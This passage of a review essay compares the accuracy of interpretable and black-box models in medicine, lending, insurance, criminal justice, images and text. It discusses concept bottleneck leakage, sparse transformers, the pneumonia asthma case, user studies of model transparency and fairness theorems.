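Model class explains only part of this improvement, because the two versions also differ in their inputs and training data. The gap also varied between the three health systems. In one of them, the logistic score did slightly better than the boosted trees in the retrospective data (0.812 against 0.807) but worse in the later prospective test (0.774 against 0.817). That system's records more often lacked trends in breathing rate and a nursing score that the new model uses.

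In a cleaner comparison from intensive care, *Machine learning model for predicting the risk of AKI* describes five models that predict acute kidney injury in patients with sepsis from the same selected inputs. XGBoost had an AUC of 0.845, logistic regression 0.785 and a single decision tree 0.786.

For predicting kidney injury after a traumatic brain injury, however, the gap between XGBoost and logistic regression was small. *Comparative machine learning to predict acute kidney injury in traumatic brain injury* reports scores of 0.620 for XGBoost and 0.610 for logistic regression when tested on 3,067 patients from 208 other hospitals. A single tree scored only 0.563, so the gap between the two interpretable models was larger than the gap between logistic regression and XGBoost. All these scores are too low for confident decisions about individual patients.

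### What a small difference is worth to a lender

Logistic regression has been the standard method in lending since the 1990s. A 2015 benchmark by Stefan Lessmann and co-authors compared 41 classifiers and found that ensembles gained 0.03 to 0.05 in AUC, according to *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026). Other interpretable models may close most of that gap. Schwartz and colleagues cite 2023 tests by Dessain and co-authors in which explainable boosting machines (EBMs) performed about as well as XGBoost. In Schwartz and colleagues' own tests on Lending Club loans, even logistic regression was only 0.004 behind XGBoost.

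The value of such differences depends on how many loans a lender makes and how much a default costs. Suppose 10,000 people apply for a loan, 1,000 of them would default, and the lender approves the 8,000 with the lowest risk scores. Assume also that the scores of defaulters and non-defaulters are normally distributed with the same spread.

| AUC of the risk score | Defaults among 8,000 approved loans | Loss at $5,000 per default |
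|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (random) | 800 | $4.00 million |
| 0.75 | 505 | $2.53 million |
| 0.76 | 489 | $2.45 million |
| 0.79 | 442 | $2.21 million |

A gain of 0.01 prevents about 15 defaults and saves roughly $10 per approved loan, while a gain of 0.04 prevents 63 and saves about $40. The difference of 0.004 on Lending Club data would prevent about five defaults. A small lender might spend more than the resulting savings on maintaining and documenting a complex model, but the savings would matter to a bank with millions of customers.

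### Insurance prices and small losses

Insurers usually set prices with generalised linear models, a family that includes logistic regression. Laub, Pho and Wong (2025), in *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing*, propose an additive model that has the same form as an EBM but uses small neural networks instead of boosted trees. Modellers can require a curve never to fall, so that, for example, a worse claims record never lowers a driver's predicted risk.

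They compared it with six other models for predicting the number of claims, using data on 163,212 Belgian motor policies. The table gives two measures of error for six of the seven models. The negative log-likelihood is higher when the predicted distribution gives the actual number of claims a lower probability.

| Model | Negative log-likelihood | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Generalised linear model | 0.3803 | 0.3686 |
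| GAM with smooth curves | 0.3840 | 0.3729 |
| EBM | 0.3801 | 0.3691 |
| Boosted trees | 0.3798 | 0.3706 |
| Neural network | 0.3795 | 0.3681 |
| Additive neural model | 0.3788 | 0.3679 |

The new transparent model had the lowest error on both measures. But its inventors ran the comparison on a single split of the data and gave no margins of error, so the ranking of the leading models is uncertain. The finding that the black boxes had no clear advantage is more reliable. The ordinary neural network's RMSE was only 0.1% lower than the generalised linear model's.

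Such a small difference can still matter for prices, because chance determines most of the variation in claims. Suppose half of an insurer's customers average 0.10 claims a year and the other half 0.14. If a model predicts 0.12 for everyone, the insurer overcharges the safer half by 20% and undercharges the riskier half by 14%. Yet if claims follow a Poisson distribution, the model's RMSE is only 0.17% higher than that of a perfect model. A competitor with better predictions could attract the overcharged customers and leave the insurer with the undercharged ones.

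Laub and colleagues also ran simulations in which the true relation was a sum of curves and pair effects. With little noise, the RMSE was 2,451 for the linear model, 2,303 for an unrestricted neural network, 2,033 for boosted trees and 2,021 for their own model. The restriction improved accuracy here, even with about 30,000 training cases.

### Recidivism and the comparison with COMPAS

The best-known comparison in criminal justice concerns COMPAS, a secret commercial risk score that can draw on up to 137 pieces of information about a person. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid's 2018 study used records of 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida. COMPAS correctly predicted whether a defendant would be arrested again within two years in 65.4% of cases, while a logistic regression with two inputs, age and number of previous convictions, was right in 66.8%.

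That result shows that COMPAS was no more accurate than a very simple formula, but it is weak evidence about model class. COMPAS may itself be a fairly simple model. The formula also had the advantage of learning from outcomes in the same county, whereas COMPAS had scored these defendants before their outcomes were known. Dressel and Farid tested model class more directly by giving the same seven inputs to a logistic regression and a more flexible model, a non-linear support vector machine. The logistic regression was right in 66.6% of cases and the support vector machine in 65.2%.

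Elaine Angelino, Cynthia Rudin and co-authors used the Florida data to test CORELS, the algorithm that finds provably optimal rule lists. The short rule lists it produced, based on age, sex and prior offences, were about as accurate as COMPAS, with roughly two-thirds of predictions correct. The proof of optimality covers only rule lists, so a different kind of model could still do better.

Later work has supported the comparison but exposed a problem with the data. Laub and colleagues note that a 2023 study by Wang and co-authors found that readable methods can predict recidivism as well as black-box ones. In 2019 Matias Barenstein showed that the journalists who compiled the Florida data had kept too many reoffenders in the two-year sample, which raised the rearrest rate from about 36% to about 45%. At the correct rate, predicting that nobody will be rearrested is right in 64% of cases.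 An accuracy of 65% is therefore a poor measure of how well a model separates high-risk from low-risk defendants, and small differences in accuracy are weak evidence that one model is better than another.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

Matthew Salganik and co-authors organised a large test of whether complex models can predict how people's lives turn out, using data from the Fragile Families study, which had followed more than 4,000 American children since birth. The organisers gave 160 research teams almost 13,000 variables about the families, covering the years up to age nine, and asked them to predict six outcomes at age 15. These included the child's school grades, the family's material hardship and whether the family had been evicted. The teams could see the outcomes for half of the families, but not for those in the final test set.

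The organisers' benchmark was a regression with four inputs: the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status at the child's birth, and the same outcome, or something close to it, at age nine. In the results, published in 2020, the best entries were only slightly more accurate than this benchmark. They explained about 20% of the variance in material hardship and school grades, and about 5% in the other four outcomes.

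The benchmark was simpler and also used far fewer inputs, so any gain from complexity alone was probably even smaller. Complex methods added little in the challenge, but the teams had only about 2,000 families with known outcomes to learn from. Such methods might add more with records on millions of people.

Different methods also tended to fail on the same families, and the errors depended much more on the family than on the technique. This suggests that the survey lacked the information that set these families apart, in which case changing the model class would not help.

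### Conditions that keep the gap small

Noise helps simple models mainly when data are scarce, and many medical data sets are small. *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which a random forest needed more than 20 times as many events per input as logistic regression to perform stably. More data could therefore widen the gap in some of the smaller studies.

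In the heart-attack audit, the flexible models gained almost nothing over logistic regression, although each model trained on about 265,000 people. That was enough data to find strong interactions or sharp curves, so the regression function for those inputs is probably close to one that logistic regression can represent.

One likely reason is that people have already summarised the information in many of these inputs. A driver's claims rating condenses years of driving into a number that rises with risk. A count of prior convictions does the same for a criminal record, and a survey respondent's rating of their own general health combines symptoms that a model would otherwise have to piece together. *Machine Learning Prediction of Incident Hypertension in Australian Men* found that logistic regression and three tree-based methods predicted high blood pressure almost equally well. It gives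 a similar explanation, that inputs such as age and body mass index have a roughly linear effect on the logarithm of risk, which leaves flexible methods little to add.

Vital signs on a hospital ward are less processed. Both a very low and a very high heart rate can be dangerous, and a reading may matter more if it has changed quickly. An earlier study, *Multicenter Comparison of Machine Learning Methods and Conventional Regression* (2016), compared models on the same data from ward patients at five hospitals. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.74 with straight-line effects and 0.77 with a smooth curve for each input, while a random forest had 0.80. Half of the gap therefore came from the straight-line effects, not from requiring a readable model. An EBM with pair terms might have closed more of the gap, but none of these ward and intensive-care studies tested one.

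## How large is the gap for images and text?

For images and text, the loss in accuracy depends on how much of the model has to be readable. Some recent models have a readable final step but leave the rest to a large network. They come within half a percentage point of an unrestricted classifier on one image task but fall 9 to 14 points short on the hardest language task. OpenAI has tried to make every step readable, but its models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary networks of the same capability, and the method has worked only for small models.

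### Why pixels and words defeat simple models

The brightness of one pixel means almost nothing by itself, unlike the inputs in a loan table. If we code bright pixels as +1 and dark ones as −1, two neighbouring pixels have an edge between them when their product is −1. No additive model can detect this edge if all four combinations of bright and dark are equally common, for the same reason that none can predict x₁x₂. Recognising a bird requires detecting many edges in a particular arrangement, which can appear anywhere in the frame. A linear formula or small tree on raw pixels therefore has a large approximation error.

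Individual words carry more meaning than individual pixels, but much of a sentence's meaning depends on word order. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words, so a model that adds up one score per word must give both sentences the same total. Scoring short phrases helps, but the phrase-based Aug-GAM classifiers were still less accurate than BERT.

The usual compromise is to let a network turn the raw input into named quantities and then combine them with a simple formula. A person can read the formula but not the network.

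### Concept bottleneck models

Pang Wei Koh and co-authors introduced the best-known design of this kind, the concept bottleneck model, in 2020. It makes each prediction in two steps:

image → scores for named concepts → label.

A neural network gives each concept, such as "curved beak" or "red wing", a score between 0 and 1. The final layer, which is usually linear, computes a weighted sum of the scores for each species, and the model predicts the species with the highest total. Designers can train the two parts separately or jointly, with one loss for the concepts and another for the labels. If the network misses a red wing, a user can set that score to 1 and let the final layer recompute the prediction.

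The standard test is CUB, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Paid annotators marked 312 visual attributes in each photograph. Koh and co-authors reduced these to 112 concepts and used a majority vote to give every photograph of a species the same values. They reported that their concept-based models were competitive in accuracy with ordinary networks at identifying birds and grading knee X-rays. However, *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) describes early models of this type as significantly less accurate than black boxes, and attributes the gap to concept lists that omit information the task requires.

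Newer versions don't need human annotators. A language model lists concepts for each class, and a vision-language model, which matches pictures with text, scores how well each concept fits an image. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) compares such models with a linear classifier that skips the concepts and uses the same image network's features directly. Those features are thousands of unnamed numbers. The table gives accuracy in per cent. SAIL and SigLIP are vision-language models.

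| Data set and image network | No bottleneck | Concept bottleneck | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places365 (scenes), ResNet-50 | 47.33 | 35.44 | 11.89 |
| ImageNet100 (objects), ResNet-50, concepts scored by SAIL | 91.30 | 85.56 | 5.74 |
| ImageNet100, ResNet-50, concepts scored by SigLIP | 91.30 | 90.12 | 1.18 |
| ImageNet100, Perception Encoder, concepts scored by SigLIP | 96.56 | 96.14 | 0.42 |

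Tapli and colleagues trained the final layer partly to imitate the unrestricted classifier, which added 3.2 points of accuracy on ImageNet100 and 1.8 on Places365. The choice of vision-language model mattered more, and a stronger image network narrowed the gap further. With the best of four vision-language models tested on the same data, the bottleneck raised the error rate only from 3.44% to 3.86%. *AnyBottle* (2026) describes a method that adds concepts only where they are needed for accuracy. It matches or exceeds its black-box teacher on six image data sets with far fewer concepts than earlier methods.

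### Scores that carry more than their names

These results favour readable models only if the concept scores mean what their names suggest. Tapli and colleagues tested this by replacing the concepts with random strings such as "hboxpfschan". A model with a linear concept layer still classified more than 85% of ImageNet100 correctly. A weighted sum of weighted sums is a weighted sum, so the two layers together can act as an ordinary linear classifier whatever the concepts are called. With a non-linear step between the layers, using random strings lowered accuracy by about 25 points, but the model apparently still classified more than half of the images correctly.

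Researchers call it leakage when a concept score carries information that its name does not describe. In an example from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), a model encoded the name of a basketball team in its score for "young", which helped it predict that the person was male.

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) measures leakage by comparing how much information about the label a concept's predicted value carries with how much its true value carries. Suppose four species are equally common and two of them have red wings. The true value of "red wing" halves the possibilities, so it carries one bit of information. A network might give the four species "red wing" scores of 0.95, 0.85, 0.15 and 0.05. These scores identify the species exactly, which takes two bits, so one bit has leaked. A user would see only that the network is fairly sure whether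 the wings are red.

Leakage accounts for much of the accuracy on CUB. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, trained classifiers on the annotators' own concept labels for each photograph. The best one identified the species in 37.5% of cases, whereas a jointly trained concept bottleneck model reached 72.6%. The annotations are noisy, and a network may use shades of colour that a yes-or-no label omits, so 37.5% is not a strict upper limit. But the model's concept predictions also suggest leakage. They matched the species-wide labels 95% of the time, although those labels agree with what annotators saw in individual photographs only 82% of the time. A model can do this by recognising the species and filling in its typical features, including ones the photograph does not show.

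Saralajew and colleagues investigated where the extra information came from by limiting how much of the image could influence each concept score, then fitting a linear classifier to the scores.

| Area behind each score | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
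| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

With patches of 33 × 33 pixels, species accuracy fell by 29 points, to roughly the level the annotators' labels support, while concept accuracy fell by only five points. Changing the area also meant changing the network, so the restriction may not explain the whole drop. Training the patch-based model jointly on species labels raised species accuracy to 55% but cut concept accuracy to 71%.

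Small patches did not guarantee meaningful scores either. When the training labels were the same for all photographs of a species, the model often scored the body, wings and tail from the head, the easiest part to identify a species by. This undermines corrections by users, because if the score for "curved beak" reflects the whole species, the final layer uses a correction to the beak as evidence about the species.

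### Channels around the concepts

Some designers accept that their concept lists are incomplete and give the final layer additional, unnamed inputs. These side channels, also called residual connections, recover accuracy because the final layer is no longer restricted to the listed concepts.

In *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues that allowing leakage is often the right choice. He trained models on CUB with only 22 concepts. A model designed to limit leakage identified 47.6% of the birds, and one with 500 additional unnamed inputs identified 73.3%. Both detected the named concepts about equally well. With a suitable training loss, users could still improve the larger model's predictions by correcting its concepts. For each species, the five largest weights in the two models had an average of 4.3 concepts in common, almost as many as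 in two training runs of the smaller model.

This is good evidence that the named concepts still contribute to the predictions. But the two models detect those concepts equally well, so most of the additional 26 points must come from information that the 22 names don't express. A birdwatcher who reads the explanation sees only part of the reason for a prediction and can't tell how large that part is.

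Debot and Marra propose measuring that part by replacing the side channel with a value that does not depend on the image and counting how often the prediction stays the same. A score of 60% would mean that 40% of predictions change when only the concepts are available. They found that leading models trained purely for accuracy relied heavily on their side channels, and that penalising this reliance during training reduced it.

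They also show that a readable final layer can make the problem worse. Suppose the label depends on whether exactly one of two concepts is present. A linear layer can't represent that rule even if both concept scores are perfect, so the model has to send the answer through the side channel. A small neural network could learn the rule from the concepts alone if it replaced the linear layer. Readers would then know which concepts produced the prediction but not how the network combined them.

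### Judging sentences from lists of facts

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it or does neither. Boufouss, Pommeret and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?*, built a classifier for this task that never receives the original sentences. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model splits each sentence into atomic propositions, which are single simple claims such as "The girls are in a park."
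2. Another model, Qwen3.5-9B, converts each claim into triplets such as "girl, HasProperty, young", using only 28 permitted relations.
3. A search adds related facts from ConceptNet, a public database of common knowledge, such as "girl, IsA, child".
4. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, fine-tuned for the task, predicts the label from the resulting lists.

The triplets form a graph of each sentence. Because the classifier receives nothing else, an auditor can check every line and trace a wrong prediction to a false or missing fact. Boufouss and colleagues define the price of interpretability as the accuracy lost by fine-tuning the same 0.8-billion-parameter model on these graphs instead of the text. (Bertsimas and colleagues use the same phrase for a different measure.)

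| Data set | Accuracy with text | Accuracy with graphs | Price in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 91.6% | 89.7% | 1.9 |
| ANLI, round 1 | 70.4% | 56.5% | 13.9 |
| ANLI, round 2 | 57.2% | 46.2% | 11.0 |
| ANLI, round 3 | 55.3% | 46.3% | 9.0 |

The premises in SNLI are short image captions. ANLI uses longer passages, and its annotators wrote hypotheses to fool strong language models. Random guessing is right about a third of the time on both. The graphs lose 3% of the text model's advantage over random guessing on SNLI and between 37% and 46% on ANLI.

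The 28 relations can't express some details that ANLI depends on. "Since 1953" and "in 1953" produce the same triplet, and no relation stands for "taller than". Adding about 600,000 training pairs raised accuracy on ANLI by only 0.6 points on average. This suggests that most of the loss resembles approximation error, because more data can't restore details that the graphs leave out.

The accuracy gap on SNLI is uncertain because the three graph models scored between 89.2% and 90.4%, two of them stopped training early, and there was only one text model. Each ANLI figure also comes from a single run, but the ANLI gaps are much larger. The gaps on both datasets include errors made by the models that build the graphs. For example, the model that splits sentences fell into repetitive loops on 7% of ANLI sentences, and the clean-up may have removed real facts.

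Boufouss and colleagues did not test whether people can audit the graphs in practice, and their classifier is still a black box with 800 million weights. A person can read all of its input but can't see how much each fact affects the prediction, whereas a linear concept bottleneck shows the weight of every concept.

### Networks with most of their weights removed

A different approach is to make the network itself simple enough to trace. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this with transformers, the type of network behind most language models, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each part of the network to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained, so each neuron had only a few connections.

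They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it with the rest of the network frozen at its average activity. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models with the same overall prediction error. Deleting a circuit severely damaged performance on its task, which shows that the model depended on it.

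The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. An attention component, which moves information between positions in the text, then copies the type of mark to the end of the string.

Such an explanation can predict failures. Another circuit measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average. The model did make mistakes on long lists, as did dense models of similar ability.

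Setting more of a model's weights to zero while keeping the total number fixed makes its circuits smaller and its predictions worse. If the total grows while the number of non-zero weights stays fixed, the circuits get smaller and the predictions improve. Larger models therefore offer better trade-offs between capability and readability, but they require a lot of computation. Gao and colleagues think such sparse networks are unlikely ever to approach the efficiency of dense ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, still lists the amount of computation as a problem, along with the difficulty of keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

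These networks come closest to being readable from input to output, but so far only for one simple behaviour at a time. Gao and colleagues studied three circuits by hand, each of which took a researcher about a day, and some neurons in the more complex circuits still served several purposes. Automated methods may speed this up. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can each be explained individually, unlike in dense models.

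### A language model with a concept layer

Guide Labs, an AI company, has built a much larger language model, Steerling-8B, with a readable final step. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how it splits the network's internal state just before the output into three parts:

internal state = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder.

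The model has more than 33,000 named concepts and about three times as many unnamed ones. Because the output layer is linear, the score of each candidate word is exactly the sum of the contributions from the three parts.

Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without the concept layer, over a thousandfold range of computing power. They found no sign that the layer reduced performance more as scale grew. All four of their measures of readability also improved with scale, including the share of the output that came from concepts. However, the concept layer made up about 89% of the parameters in a model with a 10-million-parameter backbone but only 4% in Steerling-8B. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that the layer's large share in the smallest models makes error appear to fall faster with scale.

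Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Six open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation, averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%, with a mean of 57.8%. These models also differ from Steerling in data and design, and none is a version of Steerling without the concept layer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of interpretability on accuracy.

The restriction is also weaker than in a strict concept bottleneck. The remainder is whatever the concepts fail to capture, so the three parts always add up to the original internal state, and the network can still compute any function it could compute without the layer. Randomly dropping the remainder during training only discourages the network from relying on it. Madsen and colleagues kept the remainder because removing it entirely reduced capability too much in tests on smaller models. The survey *Towards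 Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) explains such losses more generally by noting that a bottleneck may discard relevant information that its predefined concepts do not cover.

In the finished model, concepts account for 87.6% of the total size of the contributions to the output. That figure includes the unnamed concepts, so it overstates how much of a prediction a person can put into words. The billions of weights that turn the text into concept scores are also as hard to interpret as those of any other language model.

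## What does transparency give in return, and who bears the cost?

Readable models have helped experts find dangerous errors that ordinary accuracy tests would miss. But in experiments, showing people a model's formula did not make them better at deciding when to follow its predictions, and sometimes made them worse at noticing its mistakes. Simplifying a model can harm people whose strengths the simpler model ignores, and publishing a model lets people change their behaviour to raise their scores.

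### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a large research project compared machine-learning methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one data set, a network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But the researchers considered the networks too risky to use on patients and chose logistic regression.

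Their reason was that a less accurate but readable system had learned a rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die. This was true in the records because doctors usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment lowered their risk of death below that of other patients. A hospital that sent asthmatics home because of the rule would have withheld the care that kept them alive.

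Testing the model on held-out patients would not have revealed the danger, because those patients had received the same care. Suppose that 6% of asthmatics die with intensive care and 20% would die at home. A prediction of 6% then fits the test patients best. Correcting it to 20% would raise the mean squared error for asthmatics by 0.14², or about 0.02, so the dangerous model would score better on the test. A lender who sees defaults only among approved applicants has a similar problem. A flexible first stage could correct the training target only if the records included enough asthmatics whom doctors had treated at home.

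The researchers knew several ways to remove the asthma pattern from a network, such as retraining it without asthmatics. They worried more about patterns they had not found. If pregnant women also received prompt care, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but as a single weight that the researchers could see and change.

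In 2015, Caruana, Lou and colleagues returned to this problem in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. They used records of 14,199 patients, with 46 inputs each, and a much larger data set on 30-day hospital readmission. They preferred a GAM with pair terms, a forerunner of today's EBMs. The table gives the AUC of each model.

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
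| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| GAM | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GAM with pair terms | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The GAM with pair terms was the most accurate model on the pneumonia data and nearly tied with boosted trees on the other data set, so choosing a readable model lost almost no accuracy here. The old neural network had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same pneumonia data, so it was roughly level with the GAM.

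The new model also learned that asthma lowers the risk. An expert can delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. The charts showed similar patterns for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, and Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause. The charts also showed that 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero, apparently because the hospitals had entered normal rates that way.

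These discoveries depended on the reader as well as the model. The asthma rule stood out because doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but they could miss a false pattern that seems plausible. The expert also can't determine from the data how far to raise the risk for asthma. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2017) generalized from the case that even a model with an AUC of 0.95, trained on a million patients, is unsafe to use until a human expert can understand and edit it. The case shows that a model with a high test score can still be unsafe, but not how often experts who read a model find its dangerous errors.

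### Whether a visible formula helps its users

Many users see a model only while making a decision and have little time to study it. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested how seeing a model's formula affects such users, in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online.

Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The researchers varied whether the model used two inputs (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight, and whether participants could see its weights. Every participant saw all eight inputs for each apartment. Both models explained 82% of the variation in prices and made the same rounded predictions for typical apartments, so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model, not from its accuracy.

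For each apartment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. The first experiment, with 1,250 people, measured three abilities:

- **Simulating the model.** People who saw the weights of the two-input model were best at guessing its predictions. People who saw all eight weights were the worst, behind even those who saw no weights.
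- **Following the model.** People followed the visible two-input model no more closely than the hidden eight-input model. They would have done better on average by copying the model's predictions.
- **Noticing mistakes.** The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it set far too high a price on an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the weights stayed closer to this price than people who could not.

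People with no model gave the best estimates for a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, and people with a visible model gave the worst. The main results held in a second experiment with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels.

The later experiments suggest that the visible weights distracted people from the apartments. When participants had to estimate each price before seeing the model, those with visible weights corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the final experiment, a note pointing out unusual apartments almost eliminated the disadvantage of seeing the weights. A warning about unusual cases may therefore help users more than a formula does.

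These results are compatible with the pneumonia case. The participants were laypeople who received a flat payment and judged one apartment at a time. The medical researchers, by contrast, inspected a model before anyone used it, and they could change it. A hospital could have experts examine every curve of an EBM before deployment, then show doctors only the prediction and a warning when a patient is unusual.

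The size of a readable model also affects its users. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,000 people to work out the predictions of models that researchers usually consider readable, and how a prediction would change if the inputs changed slightly. People made more mistakes when the prediction took more operations to compute.

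### Understanding what a black box does

Comparisons of accuracy and interpretability usually assume that small trees and linear formulas are easier to understand than black boxes. *It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) tested this assumption with people who worked in education or real estate. One model predicted which Portuguese students would fail, so that a school could offer them tutoring. The other predicted which houses near Seattle were worth at least $645,000, so that tax assessors could decide which to inspect.

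Each task had 168 participants. Each participant saw a readable model (a decision tree or a linear formula) and a black box, with or without SHAP, a post hoc method that estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction. They had to predict the model's output for one case and name the input that mattered most to the model overall.

Bell and colleagues tested how well people could predict a model's output and name its most important input. They found no significant difference between readable models and black boxes on either task, and participants rated the readable models as more confusing. Participants predicted outputs most accurately for a black box. They identified the most important input least accurately for a decision tree, often because they chose the input at the top of the diagram.

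However, the tasks measured whether people knew what a model does, not how it works. All participants, including those who saw a black box without SHAP, received an overview that ranked the inputs by importance. This ranking contained the answer to the second task and probably helped people guess a yes-or-no output, but it would not necessarily help them find an error like the asthma rule. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that the wording of the second task confused some participants. With only 160 answers in each group, the study could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points.

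The study also compared the models' accuracy (the share of all cases each classified correctly) and precision (the share of correct cases among the 25% each ranked highest), as shown in the table.

| Model | Students, accuracy | Students, precision | Houses, accuracy | Houses, precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 89% | 77% | 89% | 85% |
| Random forest | 87% | 70% | 89% | 78% |
| Logistic regression | 88% | 77% | 88% | 75% |
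| Linear regression | 87% | 70% | 87% | 74% |
| Decision tree | 82% | 58% | 86% | 78% |

The best black box and the best readable model differ by only one percentage point in accuracy, but on the housing data, XGBoost's precision is seven points higher than the decision tree's. If assessors can inspect only a quarter of the houses, they would find seven more houses above the threshold per 100 inspections with XGBoost.

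Bell and colleagues conclude that black boxes may be both the most accurate models and the easiest to explain, but their results support this only in part. The black box participants saw, the random forest, was no more precise than the best readable model they saw for either task. No participant tried to understand XGBoost. Still, the experiment is good evidence that a model's type does not determine how well people understand it.

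### How merging people can harm a disadvantaged group

Many readable models give the same score to people who differ. A tree, for example, gives one score to everyone who reaches the same leaf, even if they differ in ways the tree doesn't use. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) prove in *Simplicity Creates Inequity* that whenever a model groups people this way, some more complex rule is better for both the decision-maker and a disadvantaged group.

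Suppose a lender has 200 applicants, 100 from an advantaged group A and 100 from a disadvantaged group D. In both groups, 90% of applicants with savings would repay, compared with 50% of those without. Seventy people in group A have savings, compared with 40 in group D.

To keep its rule simple, the lender ignores savings, so all 200 applicants fall into a single category with an average repayment rate of 72%. If the lender can approve only 100 people, it has to pick them at random, and on average half of them come from group D. The table compares this rule with four alternatives.

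| How the lender approves 100 applicants | Repayment rate | Share from group D |
|---|---|---|
| At random from the merged category | 72% | 50% |
| Savers in group D first, then at random from everyone else | 76.5% | 62.5% |
| By the average repayment rate of each group | 78% | 0% |
| At random from all savers | 90% | 36% |
| All savers in group D, then savers in group A | 90% | 40% |

Giving priority to savers in group D improves both the repayment rate and the share from group D for any number of approvals below 200. At 200, everyone is approved and the rules are identical. The first theorem is that every simple rule has an alternative that does at least as well on both measures for every number of approvals, and strictly better on both for at least one number.

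The merged category also gives the lender a reason to discriminate. The average repayment rate is 78% in group A and 66% in group D, so a lender that cares only about repayment would approve all of group A and nobody from group D. Savers in group D would lose the most, since 90% of them would repay. If the lender could see savings, knowing group membership would not improve its predictions of repayment. Under the second theorem, whenever a rule that ignores group membership merges people with different true scores, adding group membership improves the average quality of those selected but reduces the disadvantaged group's share.

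Kleinberg and Mullainathan point to a possible real case in laws that forbid employers to ask job applicants about criminal records. A field experiment by Agan and Starr found that racial gaps in employers' responses to applications grew after such laws took effect. One explanation is that employers who could no longer see the record used race to guess it.

The theorems rest on several assumptions:

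- The true score depends on a person's features but not on their group.
- The ratio of group A to group D rises with the true score. In the example, it is 30 to 60 among people without savings and 70 to 40 among people with savings.
- Every combination of features occurs in both groups, and no two different sets of people have the same average score by coincidence.
- Each category gets the average true score of the people in it.
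- For the first theorem, each category fixes the values of some inputs and ignores the rest, as a leaf of a decision tree does.

Equity here means only the disadvantaged group's share of those selected. The theorems do not imply that the most detailed rule is the fairest. In the example, approving only savers raises the repayment rate to 90% but reduces group D's share from 50% to at most 40%. The rule that improves both measures favors savers in group D over equally reliable savers in group A, which may be illegal for a lender.

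The theorems also apply to only some readable models. A linear formula or a GAM can score every combination of inputs differently, so it might not merge anyone, though it can still make large errors for a minority if its form is wrong. But a neural network that never receives the savings data merges the same people as the simple rule. The harm therefore comes from discarding information about people, which is only one way to make a model readable.

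### Adapting to a published rule

An applicant who can read a scoring rule can work out how to raise their score. This is useful if the rule rewards behaviour that makes people better borrowers, such as paying down debt. But it makes the rule less accurate if the behaviour only tends to accompany good repayment and is easy to fake.

Digital lenders in Kenya face this problem because they score applicants partly by how they use their phones. For *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight built an app that imitates such a lender and tested it on people in Nairobi. An earlier version, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), reports 1,557 participants. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so the app offered payments of up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings (about ten dollars) to people whose phone use resembled that of, for example,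 a high earner.

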